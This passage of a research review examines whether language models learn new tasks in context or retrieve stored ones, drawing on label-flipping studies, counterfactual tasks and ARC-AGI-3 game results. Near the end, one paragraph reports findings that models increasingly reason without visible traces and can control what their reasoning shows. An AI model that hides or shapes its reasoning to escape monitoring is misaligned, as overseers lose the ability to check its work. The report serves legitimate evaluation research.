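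With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models barely gained from extra demonstrations, whereas the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their accuracy with correct labels. Accuracy rose much more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concluded that even small models can recognise tasks, while task learning appears only at larger scale. The random-label results may understate recognition in large models, though, because a model that learns from the pairing of inputs and labels is also misled by wrong labels.

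In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples given to five model families. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that had been 90% accurate and followed the flip perfectly would score 10%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed. No GPT-3 model fell below chance, so Wei and colleagues counted them all as "small", including the one with 175 billion weights. This makes their claim that larger models follow flipped labels somewhat circular. The classification also fits badly with the results of Pan and colleagues, in which the same GPT-3 model learned abstract labels well.

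A model that fails to follow flipped labels may still be able to learn from a prompt. On one set of film reviews, the model text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar" as labels than with flipped labels. It could evidently learn a mapping from the examples, but not one that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. Wei and colleagues found that training PaLM models on instructions made them better with unrelated labels and worse with flipped ones.

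More recent work suggests that models follow flipped labels to varying degrees. Kossen and colleagues found that even fairly small models followed them more often than chance, but less confidently than correct labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. With eight flipped demonstrations, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 followed the flip on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance. On a task about whether two questions have the same meaning, flipped demonstrations raised the same model's accuracy on the *true* labels from 41% to 72%. This looks like retrieval, since wrong examples helped the model find the right task. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts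 answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

Learning flipped labels doesn't seem to depend on attention alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention, and hybrid models, which combine the two, also learned them, though attention-based models gained most from extra demonstrations.

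A model that learns to flip every label may not be inferring a new task either. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a language model that needed many more demonstrations to flip its sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A formula for updating beliefs predicted its behaviour closely (a correlation of 0.96). On the Bayesian account of retrieval, flipping might be slow because the flipped task starts with very low odds. Suppose the odds are a million to one against it, and each demonstration shifts them tenfold in its favour. After six demonstrations the odds are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one in favour. A model could thus appear to learn the flipped task gradually when it is only selecting a stored one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows a similar shift with off-by-one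 sums. The model first retrieved ordinary addition and added the extra one only after more examples.

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

### Competition during pretraining

Researchers can also use random and abstract labels to track both abilities while a model trains. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* for models of up to 12 billion weights, using 16 copies of each model saved during training plus the final one. They measured task recognition by accuracy with random labels and task learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted the abilities as competing when one accuracy rose and the other fell between successive copies, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition is the loss divided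 by the gain, so if one falls by 3 points while the other rises by 6, the intensity is 0.5.

Every model showed some competition, some of them more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning (a correlation of −0.59). Within one family, the larger models showed competition earlier but less intensely, perhaps because they have enough capacity for both abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) does link the two abilities to different attention heads.

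"Competition" may be too strong a word for these results. Two accuracies that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation comes from a small number of models. The experiments on Markov chains are better evidence of competition, because the researchers slowed one strategy and the other gained.

### New names for an old task

The table assumed that K contains no operation for renaming labels. Without that assumption, a model can succeed with abstract labels and never infer a new task. It can retrieve sentiment classification, h, and learn only a renaming, g, so that its answer to a review x is

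g(h(x))

Two labels can be renamed in only two ways, because either "foo" means positive or "bar" does. The demonstrations therefore need to supply only one bit of information, and one clear example is enough in principle. Six labels allow 720 renamings, which is still under ten bits. A new way of dividing reviews is much harder to pin down, since even 20 reviews can be split between two labels in more than a million ways. Flipped labels have the same weakness as a test, because swapping "positive" and "negative" is also a renaming and takes only one bit to specify.

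If K includes both sentiment classification and word substitution, success with abstract labels is recombination. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue for this reading in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights averaged above 80% when they altered the labels. When they altered the words of the inputs instead, it stayed near or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as would fit. They argue that a general learning algorithm should handle both changes about equally well because the underlying task is the same. However, a simple classifier trained on the altered inputs scored about 50, compared with 41 for guessing. The altered inputs were evidently hard to learn from, so the model's failure on them is weaker evidence against a learning algorithm than it first appears.

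Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked inside models for signs of the old task. They converted the internal state at a label into a ranking of vocabulary words. With the pairs France → Paris and Germany → Berlin, the word "capital" ranked first at one layer. With "bar" and "foo" as the labels, the score for "capital" dropped to zero. Learning that Germany is "foo" reveals nothing about the label for Italy, so this example has no renaming to find, unlike the sentiment prompt. The drop therefore does not show that abstract labels prevent retrieval in general.

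### Separating renaming from learning

A good control would keep the reviews, the label words and the number of demonstrations the same, and change only which reviews receive which label. In one condition, "foo" and "bar" follow sentiment, and in the other they follow a division that matches no familiar task, such as one based on a score computed from several features of the wording with random weights. The tester must also check that an ordinary classifier can learn the second division from the same demonstrations. If a model succeeds only when the labels follow sentiment, it has probably learned only which label word stands for which sentiment. If it succeeds in both conditions, it has learned more than that, though it may still have recombined familiar features.

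An easier check is to tell the model that "foo" means positive and "bar" means negative, without giving any demonstrations. If it does as well as it did with 32 demonstrations, there is no reason to think the demonstrations taught it anything beyond what the labels mean.

Some experiments come close to the first control. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify the writer of private messages between two members of the team. These messages could not have been in the training data, and all but one of the models beat chance. The distinction between these two writers was new, although a stored distinction between formal and informal writing would help if one wrote more formally than the other. Wei and colleagues labelled lists of 16 numbers by whether a randomly weighted sum of the numbers exceeded a hidden threshold, which is hard to describe as a renaming of a known task. OpenAI's largest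 Codex model beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by at most 9.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, changed the inputs instead of the labels. They point out that a model given abstract labels can still work out the task from the reviews. Their prompts replace some words with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, a word always gets the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" every time. In the irreversible version, a word gets a new random replacement each time it appears. Both versions leave the same words intact, so any retrieval based on those words should help equally, and the gap in accuracy between the two versions measures what the model learned from the prompt.

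With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 72.3% on reversibly altered product reviews and 64.7% on irreversibly altered ones. Across four models and four datasets, models scored higher on the reversible version in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few points. This is fairly good evidence that the models learned something new from the prompt. It doesn't show that they decoded the words, since a model could also learn that "today" often appears in reviews labelled positive. Because the underlying task is still sentiment classification, the result supports recombination more than inference of a new task.

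### Correct labels without the right rule

A model may predict the labels without having found the rule behind them, even when the inputs are divided in a new way. *Beyond Prediction* tested this with four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each input had seven or eight attributes set to low, medium or high, only some of which affected the label. A rule might require attribute 2 to be high and attribute 5 to be low. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to single out one rule.

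The models predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When asked to state the rule, they never listed exactly the right attributes, and usually named nearly all of them. Predictions made from their stated rules were only 50% to 63% accurate. Models given just one part of the rule, such as the relevant attributes, generally did not recover the rest. Models given both the attributes and their permitted levels usually did recover rules joined by "and" or "or". Adding one wrong level to each attribute lowered recovery in 11 of 12 conditions.

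One explanation is that the models predicted by something looser than the rule, such as resemblance to earlier examples. Zhao and colleagues found that models copied the labels of similar examples when they didn't recognise the task. Another is that the models had the rule internally but could not put it into words. Further training taught a 7-billion-weight model to state 97% of rules correctly, including rules combined in ways it had not trained on, which supports the second explanation. But the same training raised its prediction accuracy from 64% to 98%, so it may have taught the model to find rules as well as to state them.

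## What does altering a familiar task show?

Changing the labels in a prompt leaves most of the task unchanged, because a model can still sort film reviews by sentiment and then rename the result. A stricter test, called a counterfactual task, changes the rule that produces the answers. The tester takes a task that models do well, changes one usually unstated assumption, and describes the change in the prompt. For example, addition usually assumes base 10, and chess assumes that the knights start next to the rooks.

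Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave the method its usual form. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions, such as the number base. Ordinary tests change x to see whether a model can answer new questions, but Wu and colleagues kept f and changed w. A model with a general procedure for f should do about as well under the new conditions, while a model whose procedure depends on the usual conditions should do worse.

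### Adding in base 9

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Addition in base 9 follows the same steps as school addition, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column gives 7 + 2 = 9, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so we again write 0 and carry 1, which becomes the first digit of 100.

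A model that retrieves base-10 addition and ignores the instruction will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9. The answer 100 is harder to interpret. The model may have carried at nine, or it may have converted the numbers to base 10 (25 and 56), added them to get 81, and converted back. If K contains base-10 addition and both conversions, the second route is recombination. If the training text had enough base-9 exercises, the model may instead have retrieved base-9 addition.

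The tester also has to pick sums whose answers differ between the two bases. About a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 have the same answer in base 10, such as 12 + 34, which is 46 in both.

A model could also fail because it misinterprets "base 9". Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same change. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that puts 20 after 18 is correctly treating base 9 as having no digit 9.

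### Eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
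| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so an accuracy of 53.6% is barely better than guessing, although GPT-4 always correctly identified where the knights and bishops were. The scores are outdated because all four models date from 2023, but some of the patterns behind them still help with interpreting newer tests.

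The models did better when the altered version was itself fairly common. Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on addition in base 8, which programmers use, and 23.4% in base 9. Step-by-step working narrowed the gap to 60.2% against 38.6%. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because the procedure is the same and two random final digits carry about 44% of the time in either base. Most likely, GPT-4 had seen much more base 8. PaLM-2 even did better at placing objects on a map when north and south were swapped, possibly because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis.

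Worked examples also closed most of the gap. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples helped less and less. The rise matters at least as much, because it means the original score badly understated what GPT-4 could do in base 9. The examples may have helped GPT-4 retrieve a stored procedure or taught it a new one, and we can't determine which from accuracy.

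Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code that draws an object upside down. It drew some objects, such as a house, the usual way up, which looks like retrieval of the default task. In other cases it did turn the object, but the drawing was cruder than the upright one, so it was attempting the altered task and doing it badly. Both kinds of error lower measured performance, so a tester learns more by counting default answers, such as 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9, separately from other mistakes.

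### The dispute over altered alphabets

The longest argument about counterfactual tasks concerns letter-string analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved most types of these problems better than the average student in their study, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did worse on problems with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters.

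Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the fullest version of this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using the ordinary alphabet, 28 shuffled ones, and made-up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People scored about the same with every alphabet, but the models scored lower with the new ones, and lowest with symbols. The models could generally name the next or previous letter in the new alphabets, so they could follow the new order. On the hardest problems, people and models both did poorly with every alphabet.

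Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered problems also test counting. One of their problems uses a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains j r q a h v g m.

Suppose letters are listed in an unfamiliar order, with m two places after v and t two places after f. If q a h v changes to q a h m, then k w b f should change to k w b t. To solve this analogy, a model has to work out distances between letters in the new order. GPT-4 gave the right distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. It scored 21.7% on the analogies, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. When Webb and colleagues told that version not to use code, it scored 22.5%.

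This is strong evidence that counting caused much of the drop, but not that GPT-4 inferred a new task. GPT-4 used the code to replace letters with their positions, which turns v → m into 15 → 17 and leaves only the familiar problem of adding 2 to 6. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones. If K contains looking up positions and continuing number patterns, the model recombined them.

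Counting doesn't explain every drop, though. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple analogies to adults, children aged seven to nine, and several models. Adults scored 88% with the Latin alphabet, 91% with the Greek alphabet and 89% with a list of symbols. Children scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and GPT-4o scored 85%, 63% and 48%. The researchers also asked the models which letter came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 answered these questions well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. One weakness of the study is that the models had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to work through the problem.

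Lewis and Mitchell also ran a test that has little to do with counting. They used grids of digits with one cell missing, normally the one at the bottom right. When they moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could easily identify where the gap was. Perhaps a gap at the end lets a model simply continue the text, as it was trained to do. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

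### Reasoning models in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems to five recent models, with 600 problems for each step size:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
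| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored on the two-letter problems in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes, and even at low effort it scored 89.3% on the one-letter problems. A shuffled alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the best models.

The reason is less clear, because the problems had been online for more than two years and the newer models may have trained on them. Webb and colleagues had checked for this with GPT-4 in a 2024 preprint. With code, GPT-4 did equally well on a freshly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the problems appeared scored about the same as the newer one. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet and did not repeat either check. They also didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell how much of the weaker models' trouble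 came from the shuffling.

Some of the low scores may reflect answers that follow a valid rule other than the intended one. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules give different answers for h r q a j, and only the answer from sorting counts as correct. This ambiguity is worst when the task is to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. On the two-letter version of that task, GPT-4 with code got all ten of Webb and colleagues' problems wrong, and all ten answers followed a valid alternative rule. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% on the same task in 2026, and Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per problem.

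### When the altered version is harder

A drop in accuracy on the altered task is evidence that the model isn't using a general procedure only if the two versions are about equally difficult. Extra steps alone can cause a large drop. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps without error 82% of the time, but thirty steps only 55% of the time.

Base-9 addition may involve such extra steps, since a model might convert both numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the sum back. GPT-4 added correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10, so its base-9 score of 38.6% would follow if it got each of the three conversions right about 73% of the time. Testing the conversions separately would check this explanation, which would fail if GPT-4 converted numbers almost perfectly.

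In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same kind. They asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. The models solved 84–90% of 90 problems from textbooks and websites, but only about 21–59% of 180 new ones. All three answered every factual question about automata correctly, so they knew the definitions.

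One pair of problems shows how hard it is to match new problems to textbook ones in difficulty. In the textbook problem, the machine must accept strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a. In the new one, the fourth-to-last symbol must be a, and "bb" may not appear anywhere before an a. All three models solved the first and failed the second. But the smallest machine that tracks the last three symbols has eight states, and one that tracks the last four has 16, even without the rule about "bb". Shelat and colleagues rate 41% of the new problems as hard. The drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of retrieval. A better comparison would pair textbook and new problems whose smallest machines have the same number of states.

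*MemoReason* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that use fictional documents. Some tests compare a fictional collection with a different factual one, and others rewrite the passages, which can change where the evidence appears and how many steps the reasoning takes. *MemoReason* keeps the task fixed and changes only how familiar the people and things in it are.

A test can also keep most of the problem constant but hide one piece of information. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that in tests like Wu and colleagues', the prompt states the new conditions in full, so the model only has to apply them. In their own test, the model first has to infer the missing information. Suppose a program takes a number x and a hidden number r. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. The program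 returned −4 for x = 10. What would it have returned for x = 20? The model has to infer that r was 6 and then calculate 6 × 20 = 120.

Models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet did well when the researchers revealed r, but accuracy fell by 25–40% when they hid it. Unfamiliar code can't explain the drop, because the program was the same. But hiding r added a step, and where several values of r fit the evidence, the model had to give every possible result. The drop shows a weakness in working backwards from evidence, which inference often requires, but it doesn't show that the models were retrieving.

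Comparing models with people can partly show whether an altered task is harder in general. In Lewis and Mitchell's grids, people did no worse when the gap moved, so the altered version was not harder in general. In the alphabet problems, people also did worse with steps of two letters, so part of the models' drop there probably reflects difficulty. However, a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to the change, as GPT-4's trouble with counting shows, so human scores can't replace separate tests of the skills a task needs.

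People also do worse on procedures they rarely practise. Someone who understands number bases will still add more slowly in base 9 than in base 10, and Wu and colleagues suggest that people may need extra time to show what they can do. A fair test would likewise give models worked examples or let them reason for longer. If a model then does as well on the altered task as on the familiar one, lack of practice probably caused the gap, though the examples may also have taught the procedure.

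### Changing the meaning or only the wording

A tester can also edit individual questions. Suppose a pen costs £3 and the question asks for the price of four. A paraphrase keeps the answer at £12, and adding a £2 delivery charge changes it to £14. A model that recalls the original answer will get the paraphrase right if it recognises the question, but it will also answer £12 to the edited version. If the model fails on both, it may just be sensitive to wording. The paraphrase is therefore a control for the edit, as long as the edit makes the question only slightly harder.

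Lewis and Mitchell tested paraphrases on a set of story analogies, in which the solver picks the story that shares a causal structure with a given story. The correct story often matched the given story sentence by sentence. They rewrote the correct story to remove this resemblance but kept its events, and GPT-4's performance seemed to drop more than people's did. Some of GPT-4's earlier success may have come from the matching sentences.

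Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, added a third step. The model answers a question, answers an altered version, and then answers again after a further change restores the original. A consistent model should give the same first and last answers, even if both are wrong, so the test separates consistency from accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school arithmetic, most models were more often accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorised shortcuts. On questions about short programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

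Neither result is conclusive. A model can be inconsistent because it undid the change incorrectly, which has nothing to do with memory. It can also be consistent by copying its first answer, since all three answers normally appear in one continuous text. Lin and colleagues suggest running the steps separately when this matters.

Altering a problem can also help show whether a model that answers suspiciously early has calculated the answer internally or remembered it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. On school arithmetic in English, French and Chinese, the models were right about a fifth of the time before they had written any reasoning. On competition problems, correct early answers were rare. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had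 memorised some of the material, but that early answers in widely used languages were not just memory.

### When there is little or no drop

A small drop is ambiguous as well, because the altered version may have been in the training text. Wu and colleagues chose alterations that are unusual but not unheard of, and acknowledge that their results may overstate how well models handle truly new conditions. Testers can reduce this risk by generating a new random alteration for each test, as Webb and colleagues did with their second alphabet, or by using a model whose training data ended before the test appeared. Comparing common alterations with rare ones of equal difficulty, such as base 8 with base 9, shows how much familiarity still matters. Researchers with access to the training text can also search it for the altered version.

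Some alterations are also easy to undo. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues made premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model could swap the words back and solve the original problem, much as it can rename labels after classifying reviews. This may be why GPT-4's score fell so little on that task. Making a programming language count from 1 is harder to undo because the change affects lists but not dictionaries, so no single substitution works everywhere.

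Even with all these controls, success on an altered task would not establish inference. A model may have learned a general procedure for addition that takes the base as a setting. In that case, K contains addition in every base, and adding in base 9 is still retrieval. A well-controlled counterfactual test therefore measures how widely a stored procedure applies. Evidence of inference requires a task whose procedure is also new, which tests in wholly invented environments try to provide.

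## Can a tester build a task the model has never met?

A tester who wants a task with a new procedure has to invent the whole task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, is a well-known attempt to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the foundation's designers built the games and tested them on people.

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. People discover this by trying keys and watching what changes. A language model receives the grid as numbers that represent colours, and the foundation's prompt contains little more than "You are playing a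 game. Your goal is to win."

### How the designers kept the games new

The designers used hand-made rules and hidden test sets, and they left out instructions and cultural content. Each of these choices prevents some kinds of retrieval but not others.

Human developers invented every game, and each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The studio considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. This test is easy to pass. If each game needs a 400-line program and the two programs share 300 lines, a joint program needs 500 lines. That is only 37.5% shorter than 800, so the games count as distinct even though three quarters of each solution is the same. It is also impossible to compare a new game with every game that a model may have read about.

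Hidden test sets guard against models recalling answers. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and keeps another 55 fully private for a yearly competition. Scores on the public games are weak evidence that a model can infer a new task, because the foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The semi-private games are safer, but they could still leak, because every test of a commercial model sends them to its developer's servers.

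The lack of instructions matters because a written description of the rules could let a model retrieve a stored task directly. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on what the designers expect everyone to know about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. But a game can still resemble a familiar one without any of those cues.

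None of these measures excludes training on similar material. ARC Prize (2026) writes that the hidden games "can't be memorized", which is fair for the individual games but not for the type of game. A developer can have a model generate similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier tests made of static grid puzzles. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think on a prompt that contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. The model clearly knew the format, but this doesn't show that it had seen the particular puzzles or solved them because it knew the format.

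### Scoring by actions

A player can win a game without understanding it, by trying moves until something works. In a trial competition in 2025, the best entry was a small network that learned which actions change the picture, and it scored 12.6% on three hidden games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts actions, in line with its designers' view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If a typical person who completes a level needs h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

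(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15. Reasoning between moves is free.

Ten people tried each game without any training, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. The average person may not be able to finish them all.

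In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Such low scores are hard to interpret because very different performances can produce the same score. A model would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every game, using 3.7 times as many actions as people, or if it matched people on the first level of four of the 55 games and finished no other level.

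The scores also depended on the harness, the software that passes frames to the model and actions back to the game. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code on the record of its own moves, and designed it around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on yet another. At least in the first case, the initial score of 0% did not mean the model was unable to work out the game.

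### Tetris, Frogger and Breakout

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reviewed 160 game replays and the reasoning the models wrote as they played. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

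The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, and scored zero. In ar25, which involves mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but kept returning to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In cd82, the game with the paint, it considered falling sand and Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. The models wasted actions on moves that made sense only in those other games. A model that retrieves known tasks should behave this way when a task lies outside K.

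A more common problem than wrong retrieval was that the models correctly identified what an action did but failed to build on it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the container in paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container first and then dip it to copy the target, a failure that doesn't seem to involve any stored game.

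A replay can also show that a model succeeded by using the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false rule that a click teleports the active character, which happened to work on that level. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking targets without success. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had inferred the correct rule. The answer "short" after "tall" is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits both the antonym rule and its invented variant.

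### From below 1% to nearly 100%

By July, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). That month, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model did much better with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. On the game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings. Since the model was the same, its earlier failure on this game came largely from poor memory, not an inability to work out the rules.

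ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, its best result there, and 98.6% with the provider's harness. Its best score with the provider's harness was 99.9%, at a lower reasoning setting.

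Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer results, which show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

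Astra's notes also looked very different from the earlier models' reasoning. It invented a shorthand for each game. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists, in order, the changes Astra planned to make to two coloured mechanisms. Another, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. These notes describe the actual game, not Breakout or Tetris, and are good evidence that Astra was tracking the game's own rules and objects. However, ARC Prize picked the examples, and a correct rule in the notes doesn't show whether the model worked it out or had met something like it before.

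In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding paths, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the guards patrol. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. This looks like recombination, because searching a maze is a textbook procedure and Astra added the behaviour of these particular guards to it.

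### Reading the reasoning for signs of retrieval

ARC Prize's replays suggest a method that testers could use on other tasks without access to training data or a model's internals. The tester looks for a point where the model names a known task, predicts something that follows only from that task, and acts on the prediction. If the prediction fails, the tester has seen the model retrieve the wrong task. The tester can also see whether the model gives up the idea or explains the failure away.

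Some newer systems leave records that are easier to check than ordinary reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that keeps files of rules it has confirmed and hypotheses it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model writes a game's rules as a program and tests the program against what has happened so far. A tester can run this program on positions the model has not reached and find out whether the model has the right rule or only one that fits the moves it has made.

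The method is much better at finding wrong retrievals than correct ones. A model that correctly recognises a game may play it well, and its reasoning may look like that of a model that inferred the rules quickly. The mention of Tetris also doesn't prove much unless the model's actions fit the comparison, since people use loose comparisons to describe things they have understood.

ARC Prize's own analysis gives examples of each kind of failure but no counts, so we can't tell how often wrong retrieval made the models lose a game. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the normal test, so the analysts had to run it again in a mode that asks for more explicit descriptions of how the model interprets the game. That mode may have encouraged it to compare the game with others.

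Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Similarly, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none". That harness produces the highest scores but relies on stored reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so testers have the least reasoning to read in the highest-scoring runs.

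### New rules stated in the prompt

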